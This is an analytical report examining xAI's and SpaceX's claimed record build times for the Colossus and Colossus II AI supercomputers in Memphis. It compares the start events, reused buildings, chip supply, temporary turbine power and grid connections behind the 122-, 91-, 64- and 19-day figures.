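# Interpreting claimed record build times for AI supercomputers

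## The record claims and the stages of construction they cover

An AI supercomputer is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job (a cluster), together with the building, power supply and cooling that keep the chips running. Since 2024, several companies have advertised how quickly they built theirs. The best-known figures come from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, and are for Colossus and Colossus II, two sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI and its partners have claimed times of 122, 92, 91 and 64 days, and 19 days for one part of the work. These times are usually compared with a data center that takes about two years to build.

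A build time is the number of days between a start event and an end event. The start may be a decision, a purchase, the clearing of land, or the arrival of the first rack of computers. The end may be first power, the first training run, or the day on which everything in the claim is running. Most of the record claims give the number of days but leave at least one of the two events vague, so their exact wording matters.

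### What the companies claimed

In the first announcement, on 22 July 2024, Musk posted on X that training on the "Memphis Supercluster" had started at about 4:20 that morning, but he gave no day count. The post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024), describes "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". The H100 was then Nvidia's leading AI chip, one of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI computing. RDMA, remote direct memory access, is a kind of networking that lets chips in different servers read one another's memory directly. In *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024), Data Center Dynamics immediately doubted that all 100,000 chips were running.

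Six weeks later, on 2 September 2024, Musk wrote that the xAI team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend, and added the now-famous claim: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). He did not say what counted as the start. Counting back from that weekend gives a date in the first days of May, although Hetzner reports that xAI selected the Memphis site only in June. The count also continued past the start of training, which Musk said was in July. Counting from the same start to that point would have given about 80 days.

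Nvidia (2024) endorsed the figure on 28 October 2024, announcing that it and xAI had built the "supporting facility and state-of-the-art supercomputer" in 122 days and that systems of that size typically take "many months to years". According to the same statement, training started 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. This is the most precise of all the claims because it identifies both the starting and ending events, but it omits how many racks were in place when training began.

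A broader version of the 19-day claim was already circulating. Earlier that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had praised xAI on the BG2 podcast and counted the 19 days from "the moment that we decided to go". He said a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and, once the equipment has arrived, another year to get working. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* quotes the passage and calls the 19 days "a little misleading", since they cover only the time from hardware setup to first use. Mann's *Jensen Huang Hails Elon Musk and xAI for Building an AI Supercomputer* reports that Musk had also used the narrower meaning, telling the podcaster Jordan Peterson that it took 19 days to get from hardware installation to training. The 19 days should therefore be compared with Huang's one year for getting the equipment working, excluding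 the three years of planning, and the gap is still enormous. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer* went further than Huang and included the approval of the concept, the construction of the factory and the shipping of the hardware in the 19 days, which cannot be right if the whole project took 122 days.

TeslaMagz's *During xAi's Grok 3 Presentation* quotes xAI's February 2025 livestream presenting its Grok 3 model: "It took us 122 days to get the first 100,000 GPUs running." Teslarati reports from the same event that xAI then expanded from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. xAI also gives both numbers on an undated web page, *Our gigafactory of compute*, and says that others had told it to expect 24 months.

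The timeline on that page does not match the two numbers. It gives 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to 200,000 GPUs in February 2025, about two months more than the 214 days that 122 and 92 add up to. Work on the second half may have begun some time after the first half came online, or the two counts may be based on different kinds of events, but xAI does not explain the gap. The page is also inconsistent about the size of the machine, giving 200,000 H100s in a single interconnected cluster in one place and 180,000 in another.

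The most detailed claims are in a share prospectus. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. A prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits over false statements in a way that a post on X mostly does not, and the wording is correspondingly fuller. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, gives three build times:

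- 122 days for the first cluster at Colossus, about 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts, "repurposing the shell of an existing factory";
- 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus II, about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts;
- 64 days for the second cluster at Colossus II, 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts.

The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. SpaceX offers, as "an illustrative comparison", an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt greenfield data center, meaning one built on land with no usable building. The 122-day Colossus figure is for a retrofit, a data center built inside an existing factory or warehouse. SpaceX discloses this in the same passage, but a reader who remembers only "122 days against two years" will miss the difference. SpaceX describes the 64-day figure as showing how fast it can expand its facilities "once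 built".

| Build time | Who and when | Start event as stated | End event as stated | Capacity named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Musk, 2 September 2024 | "start" | "finish"; cluster online | 100,000 H100s |
| 122 days | Nvidia, 28 October 2024 | none | facility and computer built | 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs |
| 19 days | Nvidia, 28 October 2024 | first rack on the floor | training begins | none for that date |
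| 19 days | Huang, October 2024 | decision "to go" | training | 100,000 GPUs |
| 92 days | xAI livestream, February 2025 | none | cluster doubled | 200,000 GPUs |
| 276 days | xAI, undated | groundbreaking | "full scale" | 200,000 GPUs |
| 91 days | SpaceX, 1 June 2026 | none | first Colossus II cluster online | 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW |
| 64 days | SpaceX, 1 June 2026 | none | second Colossus II cluster online | 110,000 GB300s, 220 MW |

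### From a decision to a working cluster

Huang described the Memphis building as "liquid-cooled, energized, permitted", which is a fair summary of what must be in place before any chips can run.

A project begins with site control, which means buying, leasing or taking an option on the land or building. Physical work and most permit applications have to wait for this, but a company can order equipment before it knows where the equipment will go. Chips, transformers, switchgear and turbines can all have long waiting times, and the build time excludes any waiting before the start event. xAI benefited from earlier orders, since Hetzner reports that xAI took over AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

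Permits come next. A large data center may need separate ones for building work, water and generator emissions, and each should precede the work it covers. Design and procurement can continue while permits are pending. On a greenfield site, the builders then clear and level the ground, pour foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof. The result is the shell, a building without power, cooling or computers. A retrofit skips most of this work. Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'*, writes that xAI turned down quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction and took over an abandoned Electrolux factory instead. The 24-month figure on xAI's website presumably comes from those quotes. If so, xAI is comparing a retrofit with an estimate for new construction, and the time saved by reusing a building makes that comparison a poor measure of construction speed.

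Work on the power supply can proceed alongside work on the shell, because much of it happens outside the building. A site of this size generally needs a substation and sometimes a new transmission line, and the utility builds on its own schedule. The Memphis factory came with 15 megawatts of industrial power, according to Buntz. Data Center Dynamics reported that 8 megawatts of grid power were available in July 2024, for a data center planned at 150 megawatts. xAI temporarily filled the gap with leased generators.

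Cooling must be built alongside the power supply and meet the same deadline, because liquid-cooled servers cannot run until water is moving through the building. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) describes the cooling system at Colossus. (Supermicro, which made many of the servers, sponsored the tour, so the article is a better guide to the equipment than to any shortcomings.) Large pipes bring cool water to a heat exchanger at the bottom of each rack. A separate loop of fluid carries heat from the chips to that exchanger, and the warmed water flows to chillers beside the building before it is recirculated. Radiators on the rear doors catch the heat that the server fans blow out, so the builders did not have to install massive air handlers. Here too, xAI rented equipment it could not wait for. Buntz reports that it leased a quarter of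 the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

Fit-out is the installation of electrical, cooling and computing equipment in the finished shell. It can proceed one hall at a time. Colossus opened with four data halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. With a layout like that, electricians and pipefitters can finish one hall and move to the next while other workers install racks in the first. This is the main reason a large site can start computing long before it is complete.

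Builders install the racks late, for financial as well as practical reasons. SpaceX cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that processors and other IT equipment make up about 70 percent of the capital cost of AI computing infrastructure for most companies, and data center construction about 30 percent. Installing the racks in an unfinished building would leave the most expensive equipment idle. Builders therefore have a strong incentive to keep the installation stage short and to have power and water ready when the racks arrive.

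Kennedy describes racks that each hold eight servers of eight GPUs, or 64 GPUs per rack, with eight racks forming a group of 512. If the whole cluster followed that pattern, 100,000 GPUs would fill roughly 1,560 racks. Crews would have had to install about 82 racks a day to place them all within the 19 days that Nvidia cites. They may have done so, but Nvidia's sentence would also be true if training began on the first few hundred racks.

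Networking overlaps with installation. Crews can hang cable trays and pull fiber before the racks arrive, but can make the final connections only afterward. Each GPU at Colossus has its own network card, and each server has nine optical links of 400 gigabits per second. For 12,500 servers, that comes to 112,500 links, not counting the links between switches. Kennedy notes that workers cut every fiber run to length, terminated it and labeled it.

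The next stage is testing whether the racks work together as one machine. Some testing can start early, rack by rack, but some faults appear only when many racks run together. Buntz lists mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and random memory errors from cosmic rays. The team unplugged cables to test stability and rerouted them as needed. Data Center Dynamics thought it unlikely that real training had begun on the day of Musk's July post, because debugging and optimization take time.

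First operation is the first date on which any part of the site runs computing work. It requires only one portion of the cluster to be powered, cooled, networked and reasonably stable. Full operation is the date on which all the capacity named in the claim is running. It requires every hall and enough power for all of them, and it can bring new problems. When many thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, the site's electricity demand jumps and drops within milliseconds. The Colossus team found that these swings strained the installation and added Tesla Megapack batteries to absorb them.

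Because many stages run at the same time, a project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which construction managers call the critical path. If a shell takes 12 months and a substation takes 18, and both start on the same day, the site is ready after 18 months. Starting with an empty factory would save time only if the power also came sooner, because the substation would still take 18 months. xAI's 122 days in Memphis make sense because it had both a standing shell and rented generators.

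The claims also cover very different stages of construction. The 19 days run from chip installation to the first job. The 122 days include a lot of power, cooling and fit-out work but no new shell. The phrase "once built" suggests that much of the facility was already in place when the 64 days began. Only the two-year benchmark starts from bare land, and SpaceX does not say whether it includes permits and the wait for a grid connection.

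### Units of power and compute

Companies often give the size of a site in megawatts, which can refer to either facility power or IT power. Facility power is all the electricity a site can use, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness. At a ratio of 1.2, a site with 120 megawatts of facility power has 100 megawatts for its computers.

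SpaceX defines that ratio in its glossary, but it doesn't define "compute power", the term it uses for the size of its clusters. It probably means IT power. SpaceX says the two sites together have about a gigawatt of compute power, plus further power for running the data centers, which only makes sense if compute power excludes overhead such as cooling. Dividing 130 megawatts by 100,000 H100s also supports this reading, because it gives 1.3 kilowatts per chip, about what a fully loaded eight-GPU H100 server draws per GPU. Hetzner reports that Memphis's utility expected the whole site to use up to 150 megawatts. If the 130 and 150 megawatt figures are both right, the ratio would be about 1.15, which is plausible for a liquid-cooled site.

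Megawatts still do not measure computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent: computing capacity expressed as the number of H100s that would match it. To convert, one multiplies the number of newer chips by the ratio of their speed to the H100's. The trap is the number format. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits per number, and manufacturers like to advertise the fastest setting. Buntz gives nearly 4 petaflops for an H100 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second) and 20 for a GB200, which suggests a ratio of five. But the 4 is a speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the 20 is Nvidia's figure for 4-bit. In 8-bit arithmetic the newer GPU reaches about 10, so the like-for-like ratio is 2.5, and the first cluster at Colossus II comes to

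110,000 × 2.5 = 275,000 H100-equivalents.

This assumes that SpaceX counts single GPUs. A GB200 module contains two GPUs and a conventional processor, but 210 megawatts across 110,000 units is 1.9 kilowatts each, which is too little for two GPUs and their share of the server and network. On this assumption, the first cluster at Colossus II had 1.1 times as many chips as the first at Colossus, 1.6 times the power and 2.75 times the computing capacity. All three ratios are valid measures of how much bigger it was, but the last compares rated speeds and doesn't measure how well either cluster performs on a real training run.

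### Four questions for any claim

Build times are easier to compare once four questions about each have been answered. The shortest of SpaceX's three figures, 64 days for the second cluster at Colossus II, illustrates how far a reader can answer them from the wording of a claim.

1. From when? SpaceX names no start event. It says only that the second cluster followed the first, so the count could begin with an order, the start of fit-out or the arrival of the first rack.
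2. With what already there? A facility with one working cluster in it. How much of the wiring and pipework for the second was also in place, SpaceX leaves unsaid.
3. On what power? SpaceX credits its speed in general to "behind-the-meter" generation, which means power plants on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and to batteries. It does not say which supply fed this cluster on day 64, or whether that supply was temporary.
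4. Up to what capacity? SpaceX names 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, and says that it brought them "online". That could mean that every chip had power, that some of them had started a job, or that all of them were working on one.

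## When the count of days begins and what already existed

Musk's claim of 122 days is the easiest to turn into dates, because he published it just as the count was apparently ending. Counting back from 2 September 2024 gives a start date of 3 May. But xAI had announced its first training run on 22 July, and if the count ended then, it began on 22 March. The difference matters because xAI was still settling on a building in March, while work on the site had begun by May.

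### The start of the 122 days

Phoenix Investors, a firm that renovates industrial property, bought the disused Electrolux factory for $35 million in December 2023, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. On 10 March 2024, Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, pitched the city to Musk on a video call, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal* (2024). xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* dates the company's arrival to that month, and Ritter and Kirk (2025), in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, write that xAI had the lease "by March". If xAI got the lease after the pitch, it did so within three weeks.

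Epoch AI is a research group that tracks large data centers through satellite images and public filings. Its *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April, when an image showed the first visible sign of work, a new road on the site. People in Memphis learned of the project on 5 June. Michigan Public (2024) reports that a city council member, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, heard about it on that evening's television news. The Greater Memphis Chamber's announcement (2024) describes the project as still awaiting approval from the local development board and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region's electricity. Talks with the utilities were therefore unfinished a month after 3 May.

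The table compares these events with both possible end dates for the count. The date for the first rack comes from counting Nvidia's 19 days back from 22 July.

| Possible start event | Date in 2024 | Days to first training run, 22 July | Days to cluster online, 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's pitch to Musk | 10 March | 134 | 176 |
| Lease of the factory | by the end of March | at least 113 | at least 155 |
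| New road in satellite image | 24 April | 89 | 131 |
| Date implied by Musk's post | 3 May | 80 | 122 |
| Public announcement | 5 June | 47 | 89 |
| First rack on the floor | about 3 July | 19 | 61 |

The lease is the best argument for 22 March. It is a natural event to count from, and "start to finish" could mean from signing the lease to training a first model. Musk's wording points the other way, because his post tied the 122 days to the whole cluster coming online. July is a poor fit for that event, since Epoch AI estimates that the site had only 25,000 H100s as late as 11 August. xAI's own timeline also puts groundbreaking in May. (The 276 days on that timeline do not narrow the date down, because every date in May 2024 is exactly 276 days before the same date in February 2025.)

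So 3 May is the better reading, though it is mostly unclear what happened that day, since none of the dated events falls on it. The most likely start event is the beginning of building work, but the satellite image shows a road that must have been laid at least nine days earlier. Phoenix was redeveloping the property and may have laid the road itself, or xAI may be counting from the start of work indoors. An error of nine days would hardly matter. The time before 3 May matters more, because xAI had held the lease for at least 33 days by then and could already design the conversion and order equipment.

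Some accounts, including Wccftech's *Elon's 'Colossus' Supercomputer Built With 100K H100 NVIDIA GPUs Goes Online*, date the project's start to June, and Hetzner dates the choice of Memphis to the same month. But 2 September is only 93 days after 1 June, so a June start contradicts the claimed 122 days. These writers probably mistook the announcement for the start.

### The 91 and 64 days at Colossus II

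SpaceX gives no dates for Colossus II, so the start and end of its 91 days have to come from other sources. In late February 2025, contractors were cutting down rows of pines beside an empty warehouse on Tulane Road, at the Mississippi border. The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* describes this work and says xAI had been focused on the building "for months". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the clearing to 28 February. xAI did not yet own the land. Property records found by WREG, a Memphis television station, show that an xAI affiliate bought it a week later, on 7 March, for almost $80 million.

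Epoch matches the first cluster to a satellite image taken on 19 October 2025. That is 233 days after clearing began and 226 days after the purchase, compared with the 91 days SpaceX claims.

The numbers can all be right only if SpaceX started counting long after it started work. A 91-day count from the purchase would have ended on 6 June. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* reproduces a post from 22 July in which Musk wrote that the first chips at the site would start going online "in a few weeks". The cluster therefore came online after 22 July, so a 91-day count cannot have begun before 22 April, when xAI had already owned the site for more than six weeks.

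The satellite images narrow the estimate. On 8 September, 121 chillers stood beside the warehouse, but the gas turbines across the state line that were to power it were not fully connected. By 19 October they looked connected. If the full cluster needed those turbines, it came online between those dates, and the 91 days began between 9 June and 20 July.

Two events fit that window. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis note in *xAI's Colossus 2* that a post by Musk shows some racks already installed in July. xAI also bought a former power station site for the turbines around this time. CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) reported the sale on 21 July, 90 days before the October image. The arrival of the first racks is the more natural starting point, and the start of fit-out inside the warehouse would suit the earlier part of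 the window. Counting from any of these would leave out 101 to 142 days of clearing, buying and preparing the site.

This reconstruction depends on Epoch's dating, which is not wholly independent of SpaceX. Epoch used the prospectus's chip count and megawatts to identify the cluster, then checked them against Musk's posts and its own estimate of cooling capacity. The end date could be earlier. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and credited xAI with building that capacity "in six months" from the purchase. They measured installed cooling and could see no power source in the same picture. Even if the cluster did come online that day, the 91 days would have started on 23 May, 77 days after the purchase.

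Counted from the first visible work on each site, Colossus II took longer than Colossus, at between 192 and 233 days compared with about 131. SpaceX nevertheless writes that it brought Colossus II online "even faster" than Colossus. The second project was larger and used a new generation of chips, so it may still have been the greater feat of construction.

The 64-day count for the second cluster starts even later in the building process. Epoch matches that cluster to an image of 6 April 2026, which puts the start at about 1 February. By 13 January, an array of dry coolers, large fans that shed heat without evaporating water, was almost complete, and crews had added chillers, batteries and turbines. The cluster also needed no new building. On 6 April, the cooling for the next warehouse was only starting to go up, so the second cluster must have gone into the first warehouse, where 110,000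 chips were already running.

If Epoch's dates are right, the second cluster's 64 days could not have begun when the first cluster was finished, although SpaceX says the second followed the first. Sixty-four days from 19 October would have ended on 22 December, and Epoch still counted only one cluster's capacity in mid-January. The gap between the two matched images is 169 days. The most likely start event is again the arrival of racks or the start of fit-out in their part of the hall, so the 64 days would cover the last stage of construction.

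The figure is believable for that stage. Epoch estimates that the site's computing capacity doubled again in the 70 days between 6 April and 15 June, as another 220,000 GB300s came in. Epoch based the June estimate partly on SpaceX's stated plans, but its calculations from cooling and turbines gave a similar amount of power. Here too, some of the cooling was already half built when the 70 days began.

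### What stood on the sites or was already on order

xAI's largest head start at Colossus was the building. Electrolux finished the factory in 2013 and made appliances there until 2022, according to CommercialSearch. It has 785,000 square feet, 62 truck wells for deliveries, and 217 acres around it. xAI notes that the facility was "already zoned for our use", which spared the company a rezoning of uncertain length. Buntz reports quotes of 18 to 24 months for a whole new facility, so building the shell would account for only part of that time. At the pace of Minihard, a data center that xAI later built from the ground up, a new shell would have taken three and a half to five months. A builder at an ordinary pace would presumably have needed longer.

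Colossus II also reused an existing building. The Tulane Road warehouse has about a million square feet and dates from 2023, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so it was nearly new when xAI bought it. For a building of that size, three and a half to five months probably underestimates the time saved. SpaceX's prospectus mentions the reused shell at Colossus but not this warehouse, so an investor who sees both build times compared with a greenfield benchmark could easily conclude that Colossus II was new construction.

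xAI later acquired another warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, with about 810,000 square feet, which had belonged to the logistics company GXO. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) reported the purchase on 30 December 2025, and the Mississippi governor's office confirmed in January 2026 that xAI was retrofitting the building. That was too late for the 91 days, and the second cluster did not use it. It does mean that xAI's first three large buildings in the area were all retrofits.

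Existing power connections saved much less time than the buildings did. The Electrolux factory's 15 megawatts would have run roughly 10,000 H100s with their cooling, a tenth of the cluster. At Colossus II, Cleanview found no utility power as of May 2026, and only a small domestic gas line at the data center. On the day of the purchase, Surrett and Hardiman (2025) wrote in *XAI building new data center in Whitehaven* that a TVA gas plant a few hundred yards away would supply the site, but xAI generated the electricity itself. Cleanview cites waits of five years or more for grid power in Virginia and other crowded markets. A greenfield builder could also avoid that wait by bringing in generators, so this part of xAI's speed has little to do with what was already on the sites.

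The time saved by using the former Duke Energy power station site in Southaven is harder to estimate. The 114 acres on Stanton Road, as SuperTalk describes them, had housed a plant that sold for $475 million in 2004. xAI paid $10 million for the site, according to CoStar News, and the high-voltage lines to the TVA plant were still there. Since xAI was not drawing utility power, those lines did not shorten the build. The site was useful because it was a large industrial plot close to the warehouse, had already held a power station, and probably had a gas supply within reach. The turbines looked connected 90 days after the press reported the sale. A builder on untouched land would have needed extra time to find such a plot and bring gas to it, but the published record does not contain enough information to estimate how many months.

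xAI had a longer head start on chips. According to Digital Trends, Musk began buying GPUs by the tens of thousands in April 2023, about a year before the 122 days began. Some of the supply had been meant for Tesla. An internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, reported by CNBC, describes 12,000 H100s that Musk redirected to X, his social media company.

Those chips may never have reached Memphis. Fortune (2025) found that X was planning in 2023 to install AI equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars in Atlanta, where it leased data center space. Even if all 12,000 went to Memphis, they made up only 12 percent of the cluster. Order dates for the other 88,000 are not public, but the first rack arrived about 61 days after 3 May and Musk announced the full 100,000 another 61 days later, so Nvidia had almost certainly set aside many of those chips before the count began. If they came from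 Musk's 2023 orders, the head start was as long as a year, and a newcomer who ordered on 3 May would have had to wait for whatever Nvidia could spare.

### Minihard, a test without an old building

Someone who only wants to know when xAI will have more computing capacity has no reason to adjust its build times for a reused building. xAI got its chips working sooner by looking for an empty factory, which other companies could have done too. The adjustment matters for judging how fast a company can build, or whether it can keep up the pace once the convenient buildings run out.

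In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) argue that xAI can also build quickly on a new site. They acknowledge that Colossus and Colossus II were retrofits, but point to Minihard, a new data center beside Colossus II, as Musk's "first true greenfield". They write that vertical construction began in March 2026 and that the building would "likely" reach 450 to 500 megawatts in about five months. This was still a forecast when the article was published on 7 August, and SemiAnalysis can be generous about xAI's speed. The same article says all 300 megawatts of Colossus were built in 122 days, while SpaceX itself claims 130 megawatts for that period. The firm's 2025 article also described Colossus as built "from scratch", although it was a retrofit.

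The project's dates partly support the claim. On 3 March 2026 The Daily Memphian reported a $659 million building permit (*XAI files $659 million building permit*, 2026). Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site* described plans for four stories and 312,000 square feet on a 79-acre parcel next to Colossus II. Epoch's image of 15 June, 104 days after the permit report, shows the roof of what is presumably this building half finished. On 30 July, 149 days after the permit report, Hardiman's *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (2026) reported that Musk appeared to have acknowledged the building's completion. (SpaceXAI is xAI's name since the merger.) These dates give five months for the building, as SemiAnalysis says.

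It is less clear when the computers were running. Basenor's *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs*, a retailer's blog post about a SpaceX presentation, still described the site as under construction on 12 August. Epoch, whose latest image was from June, expected completion in February 2027, almost a year after the permit.

SpaceX seems to have added capacity sooner than Epoch forecast. It reported 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" computing capacity at 30 September (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026)), while Epoch's June estimates for Colossus and Colossus II total about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power. The 0.4-gigawatt difference is about what 220,000 GB300s would draw, so SpaceX's total may well include Minihard. But nameplate capacity can include equipment that is not yet running, and SpaceX may measure power differently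 from Epoch. By November, Baxtel's data center directory page *xAI* listed Minihard as fully operational but gave no start date.

Minihard therefore took about 150 days from the permit report to a finished building, and at most about 250 days to become operational, according to a directory. Even the longer figure is about a third of SpaceX's two-year benchmark. SemiAnalysis was right that xAI can build quickly without starting from an existing building, although its figure of five months for 450 to 500 megawatts remains unconfirmed.

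Minihard also had advantages that a first project on bare land would lack. SemiAnalysis starts its count at vertical construction, after clearing and foundations. The land was probably part of the 100 acres that xAI bought with the Tulane Road warehouse in March 2025, in which case the company had controlled it for a year. The power plant in Southaven was also already running. Ontiveros and colleagues count 27 turbines there in February 2026 and 69 in July, so xAI had to add a lot of generation, but it could do so at a working plant with lines already reaching the neighboring data center. Minihard is greenfield in that no usable building stood on the plot, so its build time is good evidence of how fast xAI can put up a shell, but weak evidence of how long a new site with no power would take.

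Minihard also helps to estimate how much time xAI saved by reusing the Electrolux factory. Adding Minihard's 104 to 149 days of shell construction to the 122 days at Colossus gives 226 to 271 days, or roughly seven and a half to nine months. This assumes that chips and generators would have arrived just as fast, and that xAI could have built as quickly as it did with two more years of practice. Clearing and foundations would add to the total, but crews could have saved time by starting the fit-out before the roof was finished. The total is still far below two years, so the reused shell explains perhaps a quarter of the gap between xAI's claim and its benchmark. Most of the rest must come from how xAI obtained its power and chips and how hard it drove the work.

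That pace may have caused problems. In September 2026, The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that Musk had replaced several leaders of the data center team after "some civil engineering concerns". A second Information article, *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, describes the new team's approach as very different. The concerns may not have involved Minihard, but they are a reason not to assume that every later building will go up as fast.

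The next new buildings are in Southaven. Strebig (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* that on 1 September 2026 the city approved the design of a data center of about 660,000 square feet, across the road from the power plant on land the city had used for police and fire training. According to Baxtel, Musk has since said that two sites in the city, named Gun Range and Spam, will hold about 420,000 GB300s and be operating by the end of the year. If Gun Range is the old police site, as its name suggests, it would go from design approval to operation in at most 121 days, with no existing building to start from. But the approval may be a poor date from which to start the count, because Mississippi regulators say that construction at three of the company's Southaven sites began before it had the required stormwater permits.

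## Temporary power and permits

The Electrolux factory gave xAI walls, a roof and suitable zoning, but nowhere near enough electricity for 100,000 chips. A builder can speed up work inside a hall by hiring more electricians, but it has much less influence over how quickly it gets a grid connection, because the utility has to protect its other customers and most of the steps have to be done in order.

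Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, distributes TVA's power. Its public update of 5 May 2025 describes the process for customers requesting 5 megawatts or more (MLGW, 2025). Engineers first do a system impact study, at the customer's expense, to check that the new load will not endanger the wider grid, and they identify any transmission lines that need upgrading. Crews then build the upgrades and usually a substation, and TVA's board has to approve the supply. The study matters for a customer like xAI, whose first request of 150 megawatts was about 5 percent of the normal summer peak that WREG gives for all of Memphis. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told Fortune (2025) that the limit on supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem".

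Mobile generators let the chips start running while the utility is still building the substation. A trailer-mounted gas turbine leaves the factory fully assembled and mainly needs a base, a fuel line, a transformer and cables. At the Electrolux site, a 16-inch gas main already ran along the road, and xAI paid for an 8-inch tap. The substation takes just as long to build as before, but it is no longer on the critical path, so the advertised build time ends before it is finished.

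xAI had no intention of waiting. Gwen Fisher of the Greater Memphis Chamber told WREG that the company had wanted to be running by 1 June 2024. Even with generators, it missed that date by seven weeks.

### Colossus 1, from generators to the grid

The first mobile generators, supplied by VoltaGrid, arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview. At the time, an old substation beside the factory could supply 8 megawatts of grid power, enough for roughly 5,000 H100s and their cooling. MLGW planned to raise this to 50 megawatts by 1 August, and Tom's Hardware later reported that it had done so over the summer. However, MLGW's update lists only 8 megawatts from the old substation in May 2025. The 50 megawatts may have been a temporary supply until a new substation opened, or xAI may never have received the full amount, so the table below gives a range for that period.

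The site's load also has to be estimated. Tom's Hardware cites experts who put the facility power for 100,000 GPUs at 155 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates the IT power for the same GPUs at 139 megawatts. The ratio of facility power to IT power is therefore 1.12, slightly below the 1.15 implied by SpaceX's and the utility's figures. Multiplying Epoch's other estimates of IT power by 1.12 gives estimates of the remaining facility loads.

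| Date | Event | Grid supply | Estimated load | Share the grid could carry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | First mobile generators arrive | 8 MW | no racks yet | not applicable |
| 11 August 2024 | Part of the cluster running | 8–50 MW | 39 MW | 21% to all of it |
| 2 September 2024 | Musk announces the full cluster | 8–50 MW | 155 MW | 5–32% |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI has doubled the cluster | 8–50 MW | 310 MW | 3–16% |
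| Probably spring 2025 | Peak of 35 turbines | 8–50 MW | 310 MW | 3–16% |
| 1 May 2025 | First new substation in service | 150 MW | 310 MW | 48% |
| July 2025 | County permit for 15 turbines | 150 MW | 310–380 MW | 39–48% |
| By 11 February 2026 | Second new substation connected | 300 MW | 380 MW | 79% |
| May 2026 | 12 turbines left | 300 MW | 380 MW | 79% |

On the day Musk announced the 122-day build, the grid could have powered between 5,000 and 32,000 of the 100,000 chips. If the first training run in July used only a few thousand chips, 8 megawatts would have been enough, and xAI could have started it without generators.

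The main change came on 1 May 2025, when the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that a new substation was supplying xAI and that the first phase of the site had reached "full operational capability". xAI would remove about half of the operating turbines over the next two months. The others would power the second phase until another substation opened in the fall, and then serve as backup.

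Cleanview bases its peak count of 35 turbines on undated aerial photographs. They were most likely taken in spring 2025, after the cluster had doubled and before the removals began. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* reports that Shelby County granted a permit for 15 stationary turbines in July, after months of argument with environmental groups. By then, xAI had been generating power at the site for about a year. The groups appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot on 15 December 2025, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online compilation.

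MLGW had expected to deliver the second 150 megawatts by the end of 2025, if TVA approved. Epoch AI's images show construction continuing in the substation yard on 19 October and cables running to the building by 11 February 2026. Cleanview infers from this that the site has 300 megawatts of grid power. Cleanview counted 12 turbines still on the site in May, which together could generate about 198 megawatts.

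Those 12 turbines probably do more than provide the backup power that the Chamber described. Epoch puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts, so the grid supply would fall short even if cooling used no electricity. xAI has also signed an agreement with MLGW and TVA to cut its grid use when demand is high. Colossus 1 therefore has a permanent supply, but part of it comes from xAI's own turbines.

### Colossus II, a site without a grid connection

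The grid could not have supplied any of Colossus II's load on any date for which there is evidence. MLGW wrote in May 2025 that xAI had first asked for 260 megawatts and had since discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts, but had not submitted a final request. MLGW would not start the impact study without one, and the site still had no utility power a year later.

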